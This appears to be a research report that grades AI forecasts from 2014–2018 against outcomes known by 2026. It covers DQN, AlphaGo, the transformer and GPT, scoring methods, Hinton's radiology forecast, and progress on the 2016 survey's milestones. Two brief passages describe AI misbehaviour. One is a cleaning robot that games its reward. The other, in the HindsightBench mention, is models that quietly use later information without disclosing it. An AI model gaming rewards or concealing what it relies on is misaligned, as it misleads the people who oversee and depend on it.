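# Scoring what people expected of AI in 2014–2018: which capabilities, risks and job effects came first

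## AI in 2014–2018 and who was forecasting it

Between 2014 and 2018, many people who built artificial intelligence or worried about it predicted which abilities machines would gain next and which dangers and job losses would follow. They wrote before large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, dominated the field. As of December 2026, enough has happened to check much of what they expected.

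Some of the forecasters asked for such a check. The standing committee of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence hoped that readers would find its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), useful "for both its failures and successes" as prediction. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues noted that the researchers they polled expected many events within the next decade, so what happened would show how reliable the experts were.

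By 2014, AI forecasts had a poor reputation. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) observed that people in the 1940s had often predicted machines with human-level general intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date had since moved back by a year every year. He thought twenty years suited forecasters because it was near enough to hold attention and about as long as they had left in their careers, which limited the damage from a bold guess. Many predictions from 2014–2018 concerned more modest, nearer-term developments, and only those can be scored now.

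### How the machines learn

Nearly all the systems that matter here are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes those numbers step by step to make the outputs better, and what counts as better depends on the training method.

In supervised learning, the main method of the period, people supply the right answers. For example, programmers show a network thousands of photographs with labels such as "cat" or "lorry" and correct it until it can label photographs it has not seen before. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best systems improved from about 70% correct to 98% in roughly five years on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, against a human benchmark of 95%.

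Reinforcement learning (RL) programs learn from a score instead of from right answers. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An RL program tries moves, registers the points, and shifts towards the sequences of moves that earned more. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) defined the aim as maximising future cumulative reward. Much of the difficulty is that a point may arrive long after the move that earned it, and the program has to work out which move that was.

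A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", a good one puts most of its probability on "Paris". People don't have to label the training text, because the next word of any book or web page serves as the right answer. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. Developers then adapt it to particular jobs with far less data. For example, a model pretrained on novels might need only a few thousand labeled examples to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

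An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. The Breakout player is one. Another is a language model told to book a train ticket using a web browser, which writes a command, reads the page that comes back and writes the next command. In 2016 the word usually meant a program that had learned from scratch by RL, whereas in 2026 it usually means a language model that carries out tasks. A sentence about "agents" from ten years ago can therefore look more prescient than it was.

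RL and pretraining can both reduce the need for labelled data. In 2016 the Stanford panel wrote that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had barely begun to influence robotics, largely because labelled data are so hard to collect there. RL might help, the panel wrote, provided that a robot could explore without harming itself or anyone else. Two years later Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, gave the scarcity of labelled text as their reason for pretraining. In 2016, though, the famous successes had all come from RL rather than pretraining.

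### From Atari to the first GPT, and after

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, circulated an early version of its Atari work as *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and published the full results in *Nature* in February 2015. Its program, DQN, received only the screen pixels, the list of possible actions and the score. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that it beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games. On more than half of the games, it scored above 75% of a professional games tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind.

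People were excited because DeepMind used one network design, with the same settings, for every game. The two authors called the result the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent, which was generous, because DQN had to learn each game separately over hundreds of hours of play. It also did poorly at games such as Frostbite that require planning towards intermediate goals.

Go, a board game with about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to search through, came next. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts, then improved by playing against itself, and used search to choose among the promising moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Accounts of how many games it played against itself differ widely. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts the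 number in the hundreds of thousands, while Grace and colleagues told their respondents that it was probably a hundred million and estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games.

AlphaGo arrived six to eight years earlier than Bostrom had estimated, rather than the ten years people often cite. Go programs had reached a very strong amateur level by 2012 and were gaining about one dan, or grade, a year. Bostrom wrote that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade, and the size of his error depends on whether that decade starts in 2012 or 2014. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that researchers who worked on game-playing programs thought grandmaster strength in Go was still a decade or more away, and Hassabis writes much the same. Bostrom's estimate is better evidence because he published it beforehand, while the other two are looking back and Hassabis leads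 the laboratory that built the program. Bostrom's extrapolation was reasonable, but it assumed that the rate of improvement would hold. DeepMind exceeded that rate by adding deep neural networks, which according to Plaat most specialists had thought too slow and inaccurate for games.

Progress in language looked slower. Bostrom reported a common view that fully human-level language understanding was "AI-complete", meaning that anyone who achieved it would already have built a machine that could do everything else, or be very close to building one. In September 2016 the Stanford panel said research was only then shifting towards systems that could hold a dialogue.

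A design from machine translation changed this. In June 2017, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The transformer is a network that relates the words of a passage to one another directly, through a mechanism called attention. Earlier designs mostly processed a sentence in sequence. Their model scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was more than two points above the previous best. It also took much less time to train, because computers could do more of the work in parallel. The faster training probably mattered more than the higher score, because it made much larger models affordable.

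In 2018 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, pretrained a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance. This was the first GPT. Training pushed up the quantity

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where the u's are successive words or pieces of words, k is the number of preceding pieces the model can see, and Θ stands for its parameters. In plain terms, the network earned credit for the probability it had given to whatever actually came next. The team then trained it a little further on labelled data for each of twelve language tests, and it set new records on nine. On choosing the right ending for a short story it scored 86.5%, against a previous best of 77.6%. On one small test of whether a sentence follows from another it managed 56%, below an older system's 61.7%. Nobody reading those results in 2018 would have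 seen an essay writer in them, let alone a programmer.

OpenAI's next paper in this line of work, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, still described the machine-learning systems of the day as "narrow experts", but also reported that its model could generate coherent paragraphs. Larger models followed, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. RL then returned as a later stage of training for language models. For example, a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with what Hassabis calls an approach inspired by AlphaGo.

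In December 2026, the most capable general-purpose AI systems are large language models, many of which also handle images, sound and video. They converse, write software and do advanced mathematics, and companies use them as agents for long tasks.

### Who was forecasting

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues polled 352 published machine-learning researchers about 32 described tasks, or milestones, and four occupations; this report calls that poll "the 2016 survey". Laboratories published plans, which are a kind of forecast, and OpenAI's (2016) goals included a household robot, an agent that understands language and a single agent for many games. The seventeen members of the main expert panel, Stanford's, described life in a typical North American city in 2030. Writers on AI risk asked what a capable system might do with a badly specified goal. Bostrom considered a superintelligence,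 and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described an office-cleaning robot that games its reward. Security researchers met at Oxford in February 2017, and a year later Brundage and 25 co-authors published their account of how criminals and governments might misuse AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Labour economists estimated which occupations machines could take over; one of them, Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, sat on the Stanford panel.

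Other people also linked the groups. Owain Evans and Allan Dafoe worked on both the 2016 survey and the misuse report, and the survey paper thanks Bostrom for inspiring it. Ilya Sutskever was a named author of the AlphaGo paper, OpenAI's 2016 goals and the first GPT paper. Agreement between two of these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The survey, OpenAI's goals and the Stanford report all date from the six months after AlphaGo's victory, before the transformer was introduced. The match probably influenced the answers.

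### Date, order and form

A forecast can be right about when a capability arrives but wrong about what arrives before it, or right about both but wrong about the kind of machine that does it. Two milestones from the 2016 survey illustrate this. The median answer was 5.6 years, or roughly the start of 2022, for folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee. It was 9.6 years, or roughly the start of 2026, for writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors.

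The date criterion applies to each milestone separately. If AI first managed the essay at the start of 2023, the essay forecast was three years too late, regardless of whether or when AI managed the laundry.

The survey's forecasts put laundry before the essay, and that order could be right even if both dates were badly wrong. If laundry came in 2030 and the essay in 2034, both dates would be eight years off but the order would be correct. With laundry in 2025 and the essay in 2023, the errors would shrink to three years each, but the order would be backwards. A school or a clothing shop would care more about its own date, while a government deciding which of them to help first would need the order. The order also combines answers from different random groups of respondents, 30 on laundry and 42 on essays, so perhaps few individuals held exactly that view.

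The essay milestone doesn't specify form, meaning the kind of system that does the job. A program built only for school essays would satisfy it. So would a language model that also translates, writes code and answers a bank's customers, but such a model would bring several of the survey's other milestones within reach at about the same time. The laundry milestone doesn't specify form either, so a bolted-down folding machine might pass, and so might a robot that could also clean the kitchen. Grace and colleagues did restrict the form for some tasks, such as LEGO assembly, which had to be done with "non-specialized robotics hardware".

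Forecasters had expectations about the form AI would take, even where no survey asked about it. The Stanford panel wrote that each application of AI needs years of focused research and careful construction of its own, which suggests a machine built only to write essays more than a general chatbot. Kumaran and Hassabis, who had just worked on agents that learned to play Atari games, imagined telling the Google app to plan a great backpacking trip through Europe, and expected learning agents like theirs to help make that possible. People now ask chatbots for this kind of help, but the chatbots got most of their information about Europe from training to predict text, and reinforcement learning came afterwards.

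## Choosing old forecasts and making them scoreable

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would read X-rays and other scans better than people within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, remembers extraordinary confidence and no pushback from the other speakers on stage.

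The ten years are now almost up. Hinton's remark is good practice for graders, because they have to settle nearly every hard question of scoring to reach a verdict on it. But it doesn't belong in a tally of how well people forecast AI, since people still quote it mainly because it seems to have failed.

### Fixing the list first

A grader who works from memory will collect famous hits and misses. Dan Luu, who writes about computing, tried to avoid this by grading the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. They all did badly, so Luu added some good forecasters from memory for comparison, including Bill Gates, and admitted that this could bias the result. Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a subject helps. That may well be true, but Luu compared futurists whom other people picked with forecasters whom Luu already remembered as good.

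Long searches can go wrong too. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts*, examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of roughly human-level AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Five came from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from a close group of futurists who formed in the 1990s, largely around a few mailing lists. Another 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011–2012. Together these make 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, but only 19 fits the total.)

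Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built the collection. The institute, which one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded, had created the website that carried most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers who mixed with machine-learning researchers might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. Any apparent consensus among the 65 dates would partly reflect the opinions of one social circle.

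Some opinions about AI progress never reach print. Muehlhauser noted that most early AI publications didn't mention how fast the field would move, and that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about it. The 2016 survey partly solves this problem because it asked hundreds of researchers who might never have volunteered a date.

Graders also need the forecaster's original words. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But Muehlhauser points out that, in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services.

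A sensible list for 2014–2018 includes the main documents from each group of forecasters, such as the 2016 survey and the economists' estimates for occupations. The grader then takes every forecast in each document, or a random sample if there are too many. This still involves some hindsight, because the main documents are the ones people still cite in 2026.

### What the words commit the forecaster to

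*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) sorts AI predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans and general issues. Sorting them by what a grader can measure is more useful for scoring.

| Form | Example | What a grader can score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with a date | The 2016 survey's even odds on laundry folding by about the start of 2022 | Brier score, over many forecasts |
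| Date alone | Bostrom's rough decade for Go | Error in years |
| Ranking | Laundry before the history essay | Share of pairs in the right order |
| Research plan | OpenAI's household robot | Whether anyone reached the goal, and by what method |
| Warning without a date | The cleaning robot that games its reward | Whether the problem appeared as described |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes:

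BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of events. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

A grader can learn almost nothing from a single probability. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one. If the events really happen 70% of the time, the first forecaster's Brier score will average 0.21 and the second's 0.22. Distinguishing that gap from luck would take about 300 unrelated questions. The 2016 survey has 32 milestones, and they are related, since one language model can reach several at once.

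If a forecast gives only a date and the event has happened, the grader can subtract the forecast date from the actual one. If a forecaster said 2020 and the event still hasn't happened in December 2026, the error is at least six years. Leaving such cases out would make optimists look more accurate than they were. Counting a forecast for 2040 only if the event came early makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. Where people gave probabilities, the grader can avoid both problems by working out how likely each forecast made the event by a single date, such as December 2026, and scoring them all on that.

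Rankings avoid some of this trouble. If AI can write the essay but no machine can yet fold the laundry, a grader already knows which task came first.

A research plan implies a forecast even when it gives no date. A laboratory with limited money that chooses to work on a household robot is betting that the robot is within reach and worth more than the projects it gives up. Armstrong and Sotala treat a plan as a conditional prediction that it will succeed if someone carries it out. If the laboratory drops the plan halfway, that prediction goes untested, and only the choice of priorities can be scored.

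A warning with no date can hardly be proved wrong, because the event it predicts could still happen. A grader should therefore give it no credit for timing and judge it by how specific it is. "AI will cause accidents" deserves much less credit than a description of how a particular kind of training leads to a particular kind of accident.

### From a sentence to a claim

Journalists have paraphrased Hinton's remark in several ways. Knowable Magazine says he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* says he predicted that AI would do everything radiologists do. His actual words, quoted in The New Republic, were that "within five years deep learning is going to do better", which is a claim about performance and weaker than either paraphrase.

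Gans separates the prediction in the remark from the prescription. The advice to stop training people isn't itself a forecast, but it makes sense only if newcomers would find little work. That gives two claims:

1. By the end of 2026, at least one deep-learning system reads a common kind of medical image at least as accurately as practising radiologists do.
2. By the end of 2026, the United States has fewer practising radiologists than it had in 2016.

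The first claim is true. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. A stricter grader would want a named trial and type of scan, and the verdict might well change if the claim is held to its five-year deadline.

The second is false. According to Knowable Magazine, the profession is growing steadily. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the average radiologist's salary at $571,000 in 2025, which doesn't suggest a glut. Articles on the subject also often cite a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over thirty years, but that is another forecast and can't settle this one.

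According to AuntMinnie, Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may have meant only image analysis, but he narrowed the claim nine years after making it, when it was already clear how the jobs part had turned out. Claim 1 already favours him because it counts "at least as accurately" as "better" and uses the longer deadline.

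Armstrong and Sotala warn against weakening or strengthening an argument when making it testable. This is hard to do, and one of their own examples seems to break the rule. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible, because a machine could not recognise the truth of certain statements about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the prediction that self-reference "will be an issue with advanced AI" that programmers must deal with, which could be scored as correct even if Lucas was wrong that AI is impossible.

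The two verdicts on Hinton differ because a machine can be able to do a job without being used to do it. The 2016 survey covered only capability. It counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year, should it choose to. A milestone can therefore be met even if no company has built the system, so the grader has to judge what a laboratory could have done. Forecasts about jobs or crime usually come true only if AI is deployed, so the grader should write down how much deployment is required, and where.

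A grader also needs a numerical threshold for reliability. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks what accuracy counts as reliable. The same question applies to a robot that folds one shirt in a video. For laundry, the survey's comparison with a shop employee means that one successful fold isn't enough, but a grader still has to decide how many shirts the robot must fold and how many failures to allow.

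An AI system can work inside a company before outsiders hear of it, as DeepMind's Atari program did. The first public report therefore gives only the latest date by which the system worked, but it is usually the best date to use because anyone can check it. Public sources can also disagree. Muehlhauser describes a precise 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The two sources found for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

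Some warnings change what happens. Suppose that experts warn of a new kind of AI fraud, banks tighten their checks, and the fraud never comes. The experts can say that the warning worked, while their critics can call it a false alarm. The fairest approach is to rewrite the warning as a conditional ("if banks do nothing, this fraud will spread") and leave it unscored if the banks acted. But the grader should require evidence from that period showing that the banks acted because of the warning, since otherwise any failed warning could be passed off as a success.

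Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, presents Hinton's advice alongside a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. That shortage is poor evidence that Hinton discouraged anyone from becoming a radiologist, because technologists operate the scanners and he was talking about the doctors who read the results.

Anyone who writes criteria in 2026 also knows roughly how things turned out, which invites hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that a known outcome was always likely. The bias also affects memory. Someone who guesses that people use 30 muscles to talk, and then learns that the answer is 72, tends to remember a higher guess. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* (2023) notes that the bias occurs even when people are asked to ignore the answer and try to do so. Instructions may still help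 somewhat. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people lowered their probabilities when asked for a foresight judgement after a hindsight one. The practical precaution is to write the criteria for a whole batch of forecasts, from the original text alone, before looking up any outcome.

### Better than what?

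The share of forecasts that came true means little by itself. Luu scores the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, but explains that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones.

In the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technologies as very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, a panel of eight experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, found it hard to say whether that was good, because nobody had polled other experts on the same list in 1967. Kahn and Wiener did write that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. If that means a 90% chance for each technology, their Brier score is about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

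A constant base rate is the crudest comparison. A grader could give every 2016 milestone the panel's figure of 45%, which was available by then but describes forecasts over 33 years rather than ten. Using the share of 2016 milestones that were met would be unfair, because no forecaster could have known it at the time.

A simple trend is usually harder to beat. For Hinton's first claim, the trend was the rapid rise in image-recognition scores, which pointed in the same direction as his forecast. For the second, the simplest forecast was that hospitals would go on employing about as many radiologists as before, and it proved more accurate than Hinton's.

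It is best to compare a forecaster with a rival who had the same information. For example, on 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates attached. In his first yearly review of them, Brooks (2019) left the original post unedited and put his updates in a separate column. But rivals seldom answered exactly the same questions, so a fair comparison may cover only a few forecasts.

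A current AI model can't stand in for the missing rival, because its training data includes later events. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models, addresses this well-documented problem. A model told that it is September 2008 and asked for trading ideas can use information from the following months without disclosing it. A model told that it is 2016 may likewise use information about ChatGPT.

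### Who should grade

Forecasters are poor judges of their own work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that an article had cited for that figure and found that 7% were right, though this is the result of a single, harsh grader. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which graded him separately, rated him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment and classed slightly more than 10% of his predictions as impossible to decide. Any scheme for grading old forecasts needs a category for predictions that can't be decided.

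Using a panel of graders evens out differences in how harshly each one scores, but it can't make a vague forecast clear. The experts who graded the forecasts in *The Year 2000* largely agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers but agreed little about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

AI models have made grading very cheap. In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had GPT-5.1 grade 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a technology forum. Karpathy (2025) reports in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* that this took about an hour and cost about $58. His prompt asked for letter grades and the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, but set no resolution criteria. This is a good way to find forgotten forecasts, but using it to score them invites hindsight bias. Asking for the most prescient and most wrong comments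 also encourages the model to pick some even in a thread where nobody predicted much.

Bosse and colleagues used a stricter method, in which AI agents wrote 1,499 precise questions in autumn 2025 and other agents looked up the answers in January 2026. Three agents running on the same model answered each question, and a different model settled the 131 on which they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 questions at random and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have thrown out. The system had caught only one of the three questions that the expert threw out.

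That weakness matters more for old texts than the low error rate suggests. Bosse and colleagues had filtered out ambiguous questions beforehand, but many forecasts from 2016 are vague. The right answer for a vague sentence will often be "impossible to decide", which these agents rarely gave. Agreement between copies of a model is also only weak evidence that their answer is right. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, but each disagreed with the agent given a different prompt on 100 or more.

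A sensible check is to give the AI the written criteria, have it quote its evidence, and have a person who hasn't seen its grades regrade a random sample. The expert averaged 13 minutes per question, so one person working at that speed could grade all 32 survey milestones by hand in about seven hours.

Graders should also publish their spreadsheets so that others can check them. Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, went through their public data and found no column recording who was an expert. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) that they had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, and that at least five people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, had ended up in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it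 was a mistake.

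## Deciding which of the 2016 survey's 32 milestones have been reached

By December 2026, AI systems had clearly reached 12 of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, and another 12 on a more generous reading. They had not reached two, and there is too little recent evidence to judge the other six.

The strict count of 12 includes only milestones for which a public result meets every condition in the description. The lenient count of 24 also includes milestones for which results fall short but a leading laboratory could probably close the gap within a year. This is close to what Grace and colleagues meant by "feasible", so the lenient count better matches the question the surveyed researchers answered, though it involves much more guesswork.

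Levermore (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, went through the same list in February 2023 and judged that 10 milestones had been reached and 22 had not. He was 90% confident that the true number reached was between 7 and 15. His positive verdicts are still useful, because an ability that existed in 2023 hasn't gone away, but the milestones he judged unmet may have been reached by 2026, nearly four years later.

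Short labels leave out many of the milestones' conditions. Levermore's table, for example, lists one milestone as "Win Starcraft". In the questionnaire, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the system has to beat the best human players at least half the time "given a video of the screen". The description in the published paper's table breaks off after "at least 50", probably because the typesetting software treats a percent sign as the start of a comment.

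The forecasts below are the medians that Grace and colleagues published, in years from mid-2016. They combine answers to two versions of each question. Levermore used only one version, so his medians sometimes differ. For the school essay, for example, his median is 7 years and theirs is 9.6.

### Language and code

Three milestones concern answering factual questions. Two cover questions that are easy to look up, one for simple facts, such as how many species of lizard live in Britain (7.2 years), and one for open-ended questions, such as why the lights dim when the microwave starts (9.8). For both, the system had to find its answers online and beat an expert who also had internet access. The third covers questions with no settled answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor (10).

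Levermore counted all three as reached by February 2023. That was a little early for the first two, because ChatGPT couldn't yet search the web and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could, had only just launched. But chatbots with web search became common soon afterwards, so both milestones still count as reached, though perhaps not by that month.

The history essay (9.6) had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore still marked it as unmet. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement US history exam, which includes essays. In 2016 plagiarism detectors searched for copied passages, and a newly written essay passes that test easily. Programs that try to detect AI writing came later, so respondents are very unlikely to have had them in mind.

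For the Python milestone (8.2), the system had to write concise, readable code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given a description of a sorted list and several examples. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on code, could write programs of this kind in 2021. Even if Codex had seen quicksort many times in training, that would not disqualify it, because the milestone limits only what the system receives for the task. Grace and colleagues could have limited training as well, as they explicitly did in the Go milestone.

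The objection is stronger for a related milestone, learning to sort lists of numbers much larger than any in the training data (6.2). The system must learn "without being given the form of the solution", but a language model's training data includes the solution in hundreds of textbooks. Levermore counted the milestone as reached, but it belongs among the disputed cases.

The translation milestone (8) only requires AI to match a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. A Microsoft team reported parity with professionals on Chinese news in 2018, and Popel and colleagues did the same for Czech news in 2020. By 2023 general chatbots could translate most popular languages and most kinds of text well. A much harder milestone (16.6) requires translating from a newly discovered language, using one parallel document, as well as a team of experts could. In 2024 Google reported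 that its Gemini 1.5 model had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person using the same materials. But those materials included a grammar book and a word list, far more help than the milestone allows.

Phone banking (8.2) is disputed. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats and satisfied customers as well as human agents did. The chats were typed, and a year later Klarna began hiring people again because quality had suffered. AI systems can now hold a spoken conversation, so a well-funded laboratory could probably build a good telephone version within a year.

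### Speech and images

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of recordings with matching text from the web. It nearly equalled professional transcribers, which is enough for the milestone on transcribing accented speech in noisy places as well as a typical person (7.8). It could also translate speech into English, which comes close to the milestone on translating speech in a new language after learning only from subtitled films (10). But Whisper's training mixed many languages and many kinds of recording, so a strict grader would want a test that matches the milestone more closely.

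Reading aloud (9) is another near miss. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its VALL-E 2 system had reached human parity on standard sets of recordings. But the milestone requires speech that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's, which is harder than fooling an ordinary listener.

Levermore accepted the grouping of images of unseen objects into new classes (7.4) as reached, and there is no good reason to reverse that. Recognising an object in real scenes after one labelled picture (9.4) is harder to judge. The questionnaire's example was a platypus, but the training data of current image models includes many pictures of platypuses, so a fair test needs an object missing from that data.

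Levermore also accepted the milestone on filming a scene from a new direction (11.6), which he shortened to "Generate video from a photograph". In the full description, the system starts from a short video and builds a 3D model good enough to show, for example, a walk through a house along a very different route. Software could render new viewpoints convincingly by 2023, but on a very different route it would have to invent rooms that the camera never saw.

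### Games

The poker milestone (3.6) was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes Pluribus, which beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A tournament is a little different because players' stacks grow and shrink, but playing "well enough" to win doesn't require actually winning one.

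In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual research set, including Frostbite, on which DQN had done poorly. Levermore marked "all Atari games" (8.8) as unmet, and the console did have hundreds more. But "all" most naturally means the research set, because the milestone's description mentions earlier results on a similar one.

StarCraft II (6) is a fast strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018, and by the end of 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's European server. Some of the best players still ranked above it, however, and it received a list of units and positions from the game rather than a video. But image recognition had largely solved problems like turning a screen image into a list of units, and DeepMind stopped while its program was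 still near the top. A laboratory could probably have added the missing parts within a year, so StarCraft counts as feasible from about 2019 on the lenient reading and does not count on the strict one.

Milestone 10.2, "Explain Own Actions in Games", requires a machine to explain its moves in any computer game it plays well, in a way that feels "concise and complete to a layman". Levermore thought AI had managed this by early 2023. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about a chess program's move that would satisfy most beginners, but the paragraph may have nothing to do with why the program chose the move. The milestone's title suggests that the researchers wanted the real reasons, while under its description the explanation only has to seem right to a layperson. The case stays disputed because of this ambiguity and because nobody has tested laypeople across a wide range of games.

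Four other games milestones are undecided. One requires a program to beat the best Go players after playing no more practice games than they have (17.6), or about 50,000. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, played 4.9 million. Another requires a program to beat human novices on half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play (6.6). EfficientZero, a 2021 program, came closer to this one, passing the typical human score after two hours.

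Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, had the shortest forecast, at 3 years. Levermore found that the milestone had still not been reached after almost seven years. A laboratory that can train an AI to play StarCraft at grandmaster level could probably train one to win at Angry Birds if it tried, but that is a guess based on a very different game.

The last of the four is to play a random computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of practice (12.4). Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI progress, reports that in June Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which isn't far off what a ten-year-old would need. In the card game Slay the Spire, AI agents with software built specially for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest setting and 0 of 21 two levels up. Both games let the player stop and think,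 which a randomly chosen game might not.

### Laundry, LEGO and running

For laundry (5.6), the robot has to match a clothing-shop employee in both quality and speed.

The evidence on quality is now good. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the American robotics start-up Sunday, reports 778 successful folds in 785 attempts in unfamiliar homes. Graders started each fold at five stars and removed one for each type of flaw, and 74% kept all five. The graders allowed edges to be up to two inches out of line, which is lenient for a shop display. That autumn the company put its robots in 20 homes. According to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, the robots folded 1,860 garments there and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time.

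Speed is the problem. Sunday's robot took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a faster machine from DYNA Robotics that folds about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. In the closest comparison with people, reported in *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026), a robot from the French company Gobano folded towels through an 18-hour shift with 99.5% success, but at only 68% of a human worker's rate.

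The best argument for counting laundry is that a robot can work longer than a person. Eighteen hours at 68% of human speed equals more than twelve hours of human work, which is longer than an ordinary shift. Factories also have machines that fold a shirt in seconds once someone has laid it flat, and a laboratory might combine one with a robot that lays the shirts out. But the description requires the robot to be "as fast" as a person, not to fold as much per day, and shop clothes are harder to handle than identical white towels. Nobody has shown a system that folds a crumpled shirt at a shop assistant's pace, so the milestone has not been reached. Rivière and Denain classified basic laundry as "validated in lab", but they allowed the robot to be ten times slower than a person.

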